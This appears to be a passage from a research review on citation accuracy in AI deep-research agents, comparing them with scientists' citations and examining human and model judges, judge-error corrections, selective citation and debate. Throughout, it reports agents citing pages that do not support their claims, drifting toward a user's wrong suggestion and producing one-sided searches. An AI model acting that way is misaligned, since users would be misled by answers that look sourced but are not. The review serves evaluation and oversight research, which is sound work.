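The judging instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) avoid several of these problems. They have separate categories for sources that contradict a claim and material that is insufficient to judge it, don't count a page that fails to load as a contradiction, and allow several sources to support a claim jointly.

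It is also unclear how much data the paper used. It describes 130 research questions, but reports that 83.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's attempts and 16.7% of Pixtral Large's produced valid citations. Neither percentage is possible with 130 questions, but both would fit 30. For the experiment on search limits, the paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 would all fit samples of fewer than 60 citations. If the samples were that small, its decline from 69% at 30 searches to 58% at 150 could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too large and steady to dismiss as chance, though a third of it occurs between 100 and 150 searches.

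### Where the support gets lost

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked inside three deep research systems that anyone can download. In these systems, one agent condenses web pages, another writes notes from the condensed text, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The researchers compared sentences from each agent with the material that the agent had received. They distinguished four faults:

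- The material doesn't support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The agent had a source but left out the citation.
- The agent cited only some of the sources that the sentence needs.

Agents that handled one page at a time had few faults. In MS-Agent, only 0.9% of sentences in summaries of single pages had faults. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where summaries covered all the pages that a search returned, 62.0% of sentences did. The two systems use different models, which could explain some of the difference, but AI-Q's agent for extracting passages from single pages had faults in only 3.8% of cases. These results are better evidence that combining sources is the difficult part than the experiment on search limits, because they don't penalize a sentence for needing two sources.

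In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements its material didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Citation recall rose by about 5 percentage points when the researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it the original passages instead of another agent's notes. The method depends on a model judge, which agreed with people on 76% of the sentences they checked.

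Citation accuracy also depends on how much of each source a model sees. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop and varied how many characters of each paper it saw. When the limit rose from 400 characters to 1,500, the share of cited claims that the papers supported rose from 45% to 58%, according to an entailment model. Replacing the papers the model had found by searching with papers that human researchers had cited on the same topic didn't raise the share, which stayed at 58% with the 1,500-character limit. Larger models may behave differently.

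Models do much better when researchers compare their claims with everything they retrieved, not just the pages they cited. Eswaran and colleagues gave five models 198 questions about cryptocurrency and looked for each claim, or the data needed to infer it, anywhere in the material that the models' tools had returned. Only 1.2% to 5.5% of claims had no basis there. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 1.6%, while in *Cited but Not Verified* 41% of the same model's citations failed. The two studies used different questions and judges, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-5.2 often had evidence for a claim and cited a page that contained only part of it or none of it.

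This is little help to a user, who usually sees only the claim and the page it cites, not the other pages the agent retrieved. From the claim and cited page alone, the user can't tell a true claim with the wrong citation from an invented one.

### Comparing models with scientists

Baethge and Jergas found a 16.9% error rate in medical papers. The table shows why comparing the models' results with that rate could lead to the conclusion that models are worse than scientists, about as good, or better.

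| Study | What it counts | What has to support the claim | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas, medical papers | Citations | The cited work | 16.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, search engines | Citations | The cited page | 25.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, same answers | Sentences, including uncited ones | All the pages the sentence cites | 48.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Clinical claims | The attached quotations | 62.9% |
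| Zhang and colleagues, same answers | Clinical claims | The sections the model read | 14.9% |
| Onweller and colleagues, fourteen models | Pairs of sentence and link | The cited page alone | 23–76% |
| Eswaran and colleagues, five models | Claims | Anything the model retrieved | 1.2–5.5% |

The failure rate depends heavily on whether an audit counts citations or sentences. Audits of scientific papers start from the citations, so they miss sentences that should have had a citation and don't. In the search engine audit, the failure rate nearly doubles when the count moves from citations to sentences, partly because uncited sentences then count as failures. Scientists would also look worse if auditors applied Liu and colleagues' rule to their papers, since it requires a citation for every factual sentence, even "The Pope is Catholic".

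Whether Claude Opus 5 cites more accurately than scientists can depend on how strict the test is. Only 0.3% of its 645 claims with genuine quotations had quotations that gave no support, compared with about 8% of citations in medical papers. The model does far worse than the scientists if the quotation must fully support the claim, but auditors of medical papers read the whole cited work rather than just a quotation. Even then, only 62.4% of the cited authors in Wakeling and colleagues' survey reported full support.

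The figure most comparable to those auditors' is probably 14.9%, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that neither its quotations nor a search of the guidelines fully supported. This is close to the human figure, but the tasks were very different. The model wrote two or three sentences from a few pages it had just read, while the scientists wrote whole papers that drew on dozens of sources, some of which they may have read years earlier. Deep research reports are more like scientific papers in this respect, and models did much worse on them, though under stricter scoring.

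Even the ranking of models changes from one task to another. GPT-5 mini came first of fourteen in the test on clinical guidelines, but in the deep research test only two models had a lower rate of support. Claude Haiku 4.5 was third from last on the guidelines, mostly because it didn't quote exactly, but second best at deep research. A change of task and scoring can also change whether models appear to cite better than people. A fair comparison would need scientists and models to write about the same questions from the same sources, and auditors who applied one definition of error without knowing who had written each text.

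## Who or what should judge whether a source supports a claim?

Most of the recent support rates for models come from another model, which read each claim with its source and judged whether the source supported it. If that model is a poor judge, the rates are wrong too. Readers, subject experts and smaller classifiers can also judge support, and researchers have tested how well they do it.

### Readers

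A citation lets readers judge the support for themselves, but most don't. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment with 303 people. Participants typed ten questions of their own, read ChatGPT's answers, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations per answer. For some people, the citations were web pages that a Google search had found for that answer, while for others they were random pages from earlier participants' questions.

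In a study by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. The same model wrote the answers for every group and software added the links afterwards, so a citation did not indicate a better answer.

The experiment counted a citation as checked if the participant held the mouse over its number, which displayed the page's address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and presumably read even fewer of the pages. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but that doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Ding and colleagues think people checked because they were already sceptical. When people checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, not significantly different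 from the 7.73 for answers with no citation.

Sources can still protect readers to some extent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment measuring how far 308 people relied on a model's answers to objective questions. They found that explanations increased reliance, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Ding and colleagues didn't record whether the answers were right, so their experiment couldn't have detected this benefit.

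### Experts

Specialists presumably read more carefully than the public, but they miss a lot too. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in deep research reports. Each specialist had published in the field and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error into a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists knew that the tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them.

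Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the tests right. Of the 143 tests, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the false claims. However, they had to compare each claim with the whole scientific literature, which can take hours. They would probably do better checking a claim against a single cited page.

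Huang and colleagues then treated the experts' labels as a draft. An AI agent checked the same claims, and when it disagreed with a label, it had to submit its evidence and reasoning. An expert compared this with the reasons for the existing label and changed the label only if the agent had the stronger case. These are the results of the first round on the hidden tests, converted from percentages to counts:

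| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

Alone, the experts got 87 right and the agent got 104. After the audit, the experts got 115 right (80.4%), having accepted most of the agent's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised the figure to 85.3% and then 90.9%.

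Huang and colleagues used agents they had built to help revise the labels, then scored those agents against the revised labels. This weakens the labels as a standard for judging AI systems. The researchers acknowledge that repeated revision could tune the labels to the agents' style of reasoning, and they plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

People also disagree when they have the cited paper in front of them. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, had five life sciences students label 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited papers. Even after practice, their agreement on whether a citation was accurate had a kappa of only 0.31, while the medical-paper audits that reported kappa averaged 0.73. The students had more room to disagree because they had to choose between eight categories, including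 one for citations that don't make clear what they are citing. But a program can't closely match such labels if a second person wouldn't have matched them.

### How a program reaches a verdict

An entailment model is a classifier that estimates the probability that a source establishes a claim. It learns from pairs of texts with known labels. One such model, MiniCheck, learned from about 14,000 pairs in an existing dataset and 21,000 generated by a much larger model. Entailment models need little computing power, but many can process only a few hundred words at a time. For a long paper, another program has to select the sentences that seem most relevant to the claim.

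A model judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4o, that receives the claim, the source and written instructions. The instructions might tell it to apply the "according to the source" test and give a verdict of full, partial or no support. A model judge can read much longer sources than most entailment models and can give reasons for its verdict. Those reasons are a self-report, so someone reviewing the verdict should check the passage the judge cites rather than rely on its argument.

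In 2024, neither kind of program was reliable. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets of claims paired with evidence, with half the claims supported and half not. It scored programs by macro-F1, which weights performance on supported and unsupported claims equally, so random guessing scores about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored around 80% after extra training on the task. GPT-4, with no extra training, averaged 73% on four of the datasets and 79% on the other three. Some much smaller models did as well as either.

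Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes and attributed 66% of them to overlooked or misread details. For instance, the model accepted evidence that a party leader "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for the claim that he "became a traitor". Strict instructions to check every detail mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, because the model then also rejected more supported claims.

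Another 27% of the mistakes arose because the people who wrote the labels had seen whole web pages, while the model saw only extracts. In one example, the claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract says that by 2026, Ireland will not have been in "the finals" since a penalty shoot-out "24 years earlier". GPT-3.5 found no support, and Li and colleagues agree that the extract isn't enough. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the extract lacks only the name of the tournament. Evidence like this is easy to miss because the reader has to do a subtraction and rely on implied context.

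### Long papers and scattered evidence

Checking a claim against a whole scientific paper is harder than checking it against a short extract. In the study of 3,063 citations, a search program picked the 20 sentences from each cited paper that seemed most relevant, but it missed almost half of the sentences that the students had marked as evidence. When Sarol and colleagues gave the classifier the marked sentences instead, its score for labelling citations rose from 0.59 to 0.73. GPT-4, which was given only five sentences per citation, correctly labelled most of the accurate citations but very few of the inaccurate ones.

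A longer input doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a later experiment, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro either the whole cited article or five selected sentences. It was 69% accurate both ways, but it found only 55 of the 220 erroneous citations with the whole article, compared with 113 with the five sentences. Newer models may handle long articles better.

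Selected passages work badly when the evidence is spread over a document. Huang and colleagues tested four fact-checking systems that look for support in short search results. The systems correctly judged 52–59% of the claims in deep research reports. About 59% of those claims had support, so a program that accepted every claim would have done at least as well. The researchers' own agent searches for documents, summarizes them and then asks follow-up questions about details. With the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, it correctly judged 83.4% of the claims, at $1.16 per claim.

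The study of 3,063 citations also doesn't show how well any of the programs would check a number from a results table, because it left out cases where the evidence was in a table, figure or supplement. Sarol and colleagues describe such cases as fairly common.

### When the label is the problem

Some apparent mistakes by model judges are errors in the human labels used to score them. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks and picked out 344 where a model's verdict differed from the human label and came with a well-argued explanation. They checked these by hand and found that the label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

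One ambiguous claim depended on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. In other cases, the source gave only a surname and the claim gave the full name, or the source said 1000.3 and the claim said 1000. These cases have no right answer without a rule about how much a reader may fill in.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking of the judges. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth out of nine, behind larger models that it had appeared to beat. The macro-F1 score of the best judge in that ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. Part of that rise was inevitable, because Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels only among those that models had disagreed with. A wrong label stayed in the answer key if the models made the same mistake.

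### How often judges and people agree

The largest direct comparison is in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated systems that answer questions with citations. GPT-4o and trained human judges both labeled 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. With three labels to choose from, they agreed on 56% of the pairs. Given how often each used the labels, that is a kappa of about 0.33, similar to the students' agreement with each other. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, while the human judges found none in 35%.

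The human judges weren't always right, however. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge a sample of the disputed pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts. For pairs where the original judge hadn't seen GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original judge 31% of the time, and with neither in the rest. Some of the original judges had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others seem to have accepted claims they knew to be true but that weren't in the passage. GPT-4o typically erred by ignoring the end of a long sentence or by rating a claim as partially supported merely because the passage was on the same subject.

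Recent studies report much higher agreement. Two people checked the judge that Zhang and colleagues used for clinical claims and agreed with it about nine times in ten. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which tests citations in Chinese legal research reports, reports a kappa of 0.82 between a model judge and an expert. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several model judges matched one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims. GPT-5.2 was stricter, rejecting 12 claims that the annotator had accepted.

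Models have improved, but some of these tests are also easier. In *AuthTrace* (2026), an annotator agreed with 91.2% and 88.4% of a judge's verdicts in two samples, but the annotator saw each verdict and only had to agree or disagree with it. This may have raised agreement. In Thakur and colleagues' study, agreement rose from 56% to 72% when human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The 72% came from different questions, which may have been easier, but the judges may also have gone along with the label.

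The specialists in *DeepFact* also saw the agent's verdict and became more accurate, and the hidden tests show that they weren't merely deferring to it. They received evidence along with the verdict, while GPT-4o supplied only a label. People should therefore label claims before seeing a judge's verdicts when the goal is to measure how good the judge is, but should see both its verdicts and its evidence when the goal is the best final answer.

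### How a judge's errors distort a rate

Even a fairly good judge can give a misleading support rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that statisticians devised for imperfect tests in 1978. It needs two figures, which researchers can estimate by having people label a sample of claims. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of supported claims that it passes. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If the true support rate is $\theta$, the share of claims that pass is

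$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the supported claims that pass, and the second is the unsupported claims that pass by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and rates 75% of a model's claims as supported. The true support rate is (0.75 − 0.20)/0.70, or about 79%, so the raw figure slightly understates it.

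The same judge overstates the support rate of a bad model. If only 40% of the claims have support, the judge correctly passes 36% of all claims and mistakenly passes another 12%, for a total of 48%. A quarter of the claims that pass are unsupported. The formula corrects the overall rate for the researcher, but it doesn't help a reader identify which claims those are. For this judge, raw rates are too high when the true rate is below 67% and too low when it is above.

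If a judge is inaccurate, the share of citations it flags can reveal little about how many have errors. In the test by Sarol and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro, when given selected sentences, found 51% of the citations with errors. If errors were about as common in that test as in the full set of 3,063 citations, its overall accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged about 20% of the sound ones. At those rates, it would flag about 20% of citations if none had errors and only about 51% if all of them did.

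Sarol and colleagues ran the judge on another 2,898 citations to highly cited papers, and it flagged 34%. Assuming the judge flags 20% of sound citations, the formula gives an error rate of about 44%. If it flags 15% or 25% of them instead, the estimate becomes 52% or 34%, respectively. This isn't good evidence that the error rate in medical papers is higher than the one in six that human auditors found.

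*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable in this way as sensitivity and specificity fall. Comparing two models is riskier still, because the judge may catch one model's mistakes more often than the other's. Suppose the cited sources support 60% of each model's claims, and the judge passes 90% of the supported claims from each. It rejects 80% of the first model's unsupported claims but only 60% of the second's. Correcting both results with the judge's error rates on the first model gives 60% for the first and 71% for the second, although the true figure is 60% for both.

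In Fiedler's test on biology exam questions, sharing error rates between models in this way made the better model appear clearly the worse of the two. Having people label a sample from each model fixes this. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled items make the uncertainty range for a corrected rate less than ten percentage points wide.

### Does a model judge only move the trust?

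Critics of model judges say that a reader who can't trust one model gains little by asking a second, which may have learned the same errors or even be the same model. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged citations in Bing's answers with about 85% accuracy, but cautions that the result could have been biased because GPT-4 had also written the answers.

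Thakur and colleagues found signs that models from different companies share habits. On the disputed pairs, Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more than with any person. Both models chose "partial support" for about half of the pairs, while the independent person chose "full support" for half. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

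Defenders reply that the judge only has to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and that it is given both. Anyone can measure its error rate by reading the same passages for a sample of its verdicts. By contrast, experiments that plant a cue to test a model's explanations check only one known influence at a time.

The defenders have the better case, provided the judge has passed such a test on similar material. A judge that does well on short extracts may fail on whole papers, and its measured error rates no longer apply if developers train a model to get favorable verdicts from it. Trust does move to the judge, but people can measure how reliable the judge is. Their measurements are most reliable for claims with full support or none, because people often disagree about partial support.

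### Rules first, then judges, then people

The results favour dividing the work. Fixed rules check whether the source exists and contains the quoted words, a model judge then decides whether it supports the claim, and people review disputed cases and a sample of the verdicts. Some evidence supports each step, though it comes mostly from separate studies.

Rules can settle many cases when the question is narrow. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checked the fields of references, such as titles and years. Exact or normalized matching settled 94.1% of the fields, and a model judge handled the rest. A person agreed with the judge on only 80.4% of a sample of the fields it handled. But even if the judge were wrong about a fifth of them, the verdict would change for only about 1% of all fields. Rules can settle less when the question is whether a source supports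 a claim, because nearly every claim with a genuine quotation still needs a judgement.

Rules can also catch a judge's known mistakes. The judge in *LLMpedia* (2026) sometimes labelled a claim "refuted" when the evidence did not mention it. A program searched the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed those verdicts to "insufficient". This corrected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

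Requiring several judges to agree makes a pass more reliable but rejects many supported claims. In *A²Search* (2025), four models judged whether retrieved evidence supported 208,829 answers. People agreed with 64% of the passes when one judge's approval was enough, and with 99% when all four had to approve. But that stricter rule kept only about a quarter of the supported answers that at least one judge had passed. That may be acceptable for choosing training data, as in *A²Search*, but someone checking a medical report would have to review the rejected claims by hand.

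Sending people only the disputed claims saves much of their time. Seo and colleagues had to inspect fewer than 20% of their 1,749 claims. In *DeepFact*, experts first worked on all 621 claims, then on only 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits. Those audits took about a third of the total expert time and produced the whole rise from 60.8% to 90.9%.

Disputes can't reveal an error that the person and the model share, as with the 16 hidden tests that both got wrong in the first audit. The experts corrected none of them in that round because the agent had no better answer. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the claims everyone agrees on, preferably before seeing anyone else's verdict.

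## What happens when genuine evidence is selected to favour one side?

Even a judge that never made a mistake would read only the claim and the source cited for it, so it couldn't notice evidence that the answer left out. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and 20 independent studies each have a 5% chance of wrongly finding that it works. The chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

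If only one of 20 studies finds that a treatment works, a model can still write "a trial found that the treatment works", cite that trial and quote its main result. The trial exists, it contains the quoted words, and they fully support the sentence. Checking these three things would give the same results if the other 19 studies had also found a benefit, or if nobody had carried them out.

In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Bishop (2019) calculates how much missing studies can change a conclusion. The calculation assumes that each study has a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the effect is real (0.80/0.05), and a negative result is 4.75 times as likely if it isn't (0.95/0.20). Someone who starts at even odds and reads three positive and three negative studies should put the odds at about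 38 to 1 in favour of the effect. Adding four missing negative studies changes the odds to about 13 to 1 against.

Using the same numbers, a reader who sees only the one positive study out of the 20 should think the treatment probably works, at odds of 16 to 1. Given all 20 studies, the odds are hundreds of billions to one against it.

### Selective citation by scientists

Researchers can measure selective citation by collecting every paper on a question and recording which ones the others cite. The best-known example concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also accumulates in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, found 242 papers that discussed this belief and 675 citations between them.

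Greenberg compared ten papers that reported original data. Four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each. Citation was even more selective in papers that described cell cultures or animals as models of the disease, where 31 of the 32 citations to original data went to the four supportive papers.

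The neglected evidence was not obviously weaker. Three of the six neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. That laboratory had also written two of the neglected papers, so hostility towards particular researchers can't explain the neglect. It never cited one of those two papers again, although it cited other original data on beta amyloid 104 times.

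Nobody published an argument against the contrary data. To test whether selective citation alone could explain the belief's standing, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary papers available at the time. He scored each paper's authority by how papers cited one another, much as a search engine ranks web pages. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

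Greenberg chose a belief that he thought was held more firmly than the evidence justified, so his study shows how far selective citation can go, not how common it is. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, found a milder bias in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastic food containers. The 169 papers they examined could have cited one another 12,432 times and did so 808 times. Papers that reported harm were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for study design.

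Other influences were stronger. For example, authors were about five times as likely to cite a paper they had helped write. Papers weren't noticeably more likely to cite results that matched their own, which suggests the bias came more from a general preference for positive findings than from authors defending their positions. Urlings and colleagues also cite a review of 52 earlier studies, in which 29 found citation bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none.

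Citations across a field can look fairly balanced even when many individual papers cite only one side. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examined how 62 reviews published between 1969 and 1984 cited four randomised trials of fat-controlled diets for people who already had heart disease. One trial supported the diets and three didn't. The supportive trial received 57 citations and the other three received 64 in total, but 23 of the 28 reviews that endorsed the diets cited only the supportive trial. Only nine of the 62 reviews cited all four. Anyone who checked the citations in those 23 reviews would have found a real trial that supported the diets, as the reviews claimed.

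A model that relies on reviews may repeat their selection of evidence. A model that finds papers by following reference lists may do the same, since these lists lead mostly to papers that other authors chose to cite. Urlings and colleagues avoided reference lists for that reason, and 60 of the 169 papers they collected had no citations from the others.

### One-sided searches by research agents

Models also select evidence themselves, and a model that cites accurately can still give one-sided answers. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to commercial search engines and research agents, and counted an answer as one-sided if it contained no statements for one of the sides. GPT-5's deep research mode had the most accurate citations of any system tested, with 79.1% supporting the statement they were attached to, but it gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of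 the questions. Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper gave one-sided answers to 94.8%.

The measure can be too lenient or too strict. A report needs only one sentence for the other side to pass, and GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements. Some questions asked for one side, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, so a one-sided answer may have been what the user wanted. The test also didn't establish how much evidence there was for each side.

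Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had more control because they wrote the evidence themselves, as small collections of documents about fictional people and events. Some documents pointed to the right answer and some to a wrong one. In one condition, the user just asked the question. In another, the user added "I believe the answer is" followed by the wrong name, said they weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The table shows how much the suggestion reduced three measures, in percentage points. Negative numbers are increases.

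| Model | Correct answers | Contrary evidence appeared in search results | Model opened contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the contrary documents. Qwen3-Next usually found them but was much less likely to open them. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened them about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, so their problem was how they used the evidence. Two other Claude models, like Opus 5, showed no detectable effect.

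The GPT-5.6 results may reflect how Luna worded its searches rather than a preference for agreeable evidence. Luna tended to include the suggested name in its queries, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it. Xiao and Yu couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, the user didn't see the documents that could have corrected the answer.

The order of search results also matters. In the same study, most models were 8 to 66 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the first page listed the misleading document above the correct one rather than below it. The effect almost disappeared when the models received all the evidence at once and didn't have to search.

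Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how far the balance of evidence an agent reads differs from the balance in all the documents available to it. They scored each document from −1 to 1 for how strongly it opposed or supported a claim. They then compared the average score of the documents the agent had opened with the target, which was the average for the whole collection.

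In one experiment, researchers gave a publicly available research agent 36 debatable questions and changed only the order in which its search tool listed the documents. After the agent had opened two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 depending on whether supporting or opposing documents were listed first. In 49% of runs, the documents it had read leaned a different way from the whole collection, with "neutral" counting as a third direction. Two documents is a very small number, and real agents often read dozens. But the bias can build up as the search continues, because what an agent reads affects what it looks for next. By the fourth search, 64% of the paired runs had produced different queries.

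### Two advocates with real quotations

If a writer selects evidence to favour one side, an opponent could supply the evidence left out. Researchers have tested this arrangement, called debate, mainly as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each argument came with up to three genuine passages from the story. Judges who hadn't read the story then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with access to the full text.

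On about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the selected passages, and 71.7% when they saw both the passages and the arguments. On the other questions too, seeing passages from both sides improved accuracy, and adding the arguments did not improve it further. About a quarter of the judges surveyed afterwards said they came to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

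Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection but had models do the arguing. The debaters could read the story and the judges couldn't. A program compared every quotation with the text and marked the exact matches as verified, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. In a debate, two models argued for different answers over three rounds. In a "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. These are the percentages of correct judgements:

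| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60 | 48 |
| One adviser | 78 | 54 |
| Two opposing debaters | 88 | 76 |

The single adviser is in the same position as a model that answers with citations. All its verified quotations were genuine, yet judges made nearly twice as many mistakes with it as with two debaters. Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that, with a single adviser, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the key passages out of an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with the same result, in which human advisers obscured the relevant evidence. When Khan and colleagues made the single adviser more persuasive, model judges became less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made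 them more accurate.

The chance to reply does not seem to explain the different results, even though the 2022 arguments were independent and the 2024 debaters could attack each other's claims. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and people still did no better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

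A more likely explanation is that the judges in the 2024 experiment relied more on the debaters for evidence. In the 2022 experiment, judges could search the story themselves, though only for 90 seconds. In the 2024 experiment, they saw only what the debaters quoted, so the opposing debater's quotations gave them evidence they couldn't have found themselves. The two studies' findings about the arguments are also consistent. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best with quotations from both sides and no arguments, and worst with arguments and no quotations, though they didn't test this with people.

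Both studies used short stories in which one answer was clearly right and the advocates had the whole text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead tested factual claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Results for model judges are mixed. In the COVID-19 study, models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But the main finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is that debate helps people correct their judgments but does not help weaker models do so.

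Debate also has a weakness when the evidence is very uneven. In the example with 20 studies, one advocate could cite the false positive and the other a negative trial, and the judge might conclude that the evidence was split. To prevent this, the second advocate would also have to report how many studies found each result, and someone would have to check that count against a search.

### Looking for what the answer left out

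One remedy is to decide on the search before seeing any results. Urlings and colleagues published their plan before collecting data. They used deliberately broad search terms, which returned 3,412 publications, and two researchers independently decided which belonged in the study. A model could work the same way, with software running a fixed list of queries so that early results couldn't influence later queries, but the model couldn't then follow up on anything unexpected. A fixed search can also be biased from the start if whoever writes the queries favours one side.

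A model's description of its search, given afterwards, isn't enough to rule out selective citation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines a related problem, in which someone explains a model's decision by selecting convenient examples of what would have changed it. Even if others can reproduce the stated procedure, they can't be sure that that person followed it or didn't discard other results. The paper recommends setting the rules in advance because cherry-picking is so hard to detect afterwards. For citations, the software that runs the searches can log them, so nobody has to rely on the model's description.

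Another approach, tested by Xiao and Yu, is to tell the model to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. With the wrong suggestion still in the prompt, Qwen3-Next opened contrary documents 22.5 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened hardly any more contrary documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. The instruction is easy to add and worth trying, but these results don't show that it will work on a new model. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) proposes a more thorough version, in which an agent writes down several competing hypotheses, searches for evidence on each in parallel, and compares what it finds.

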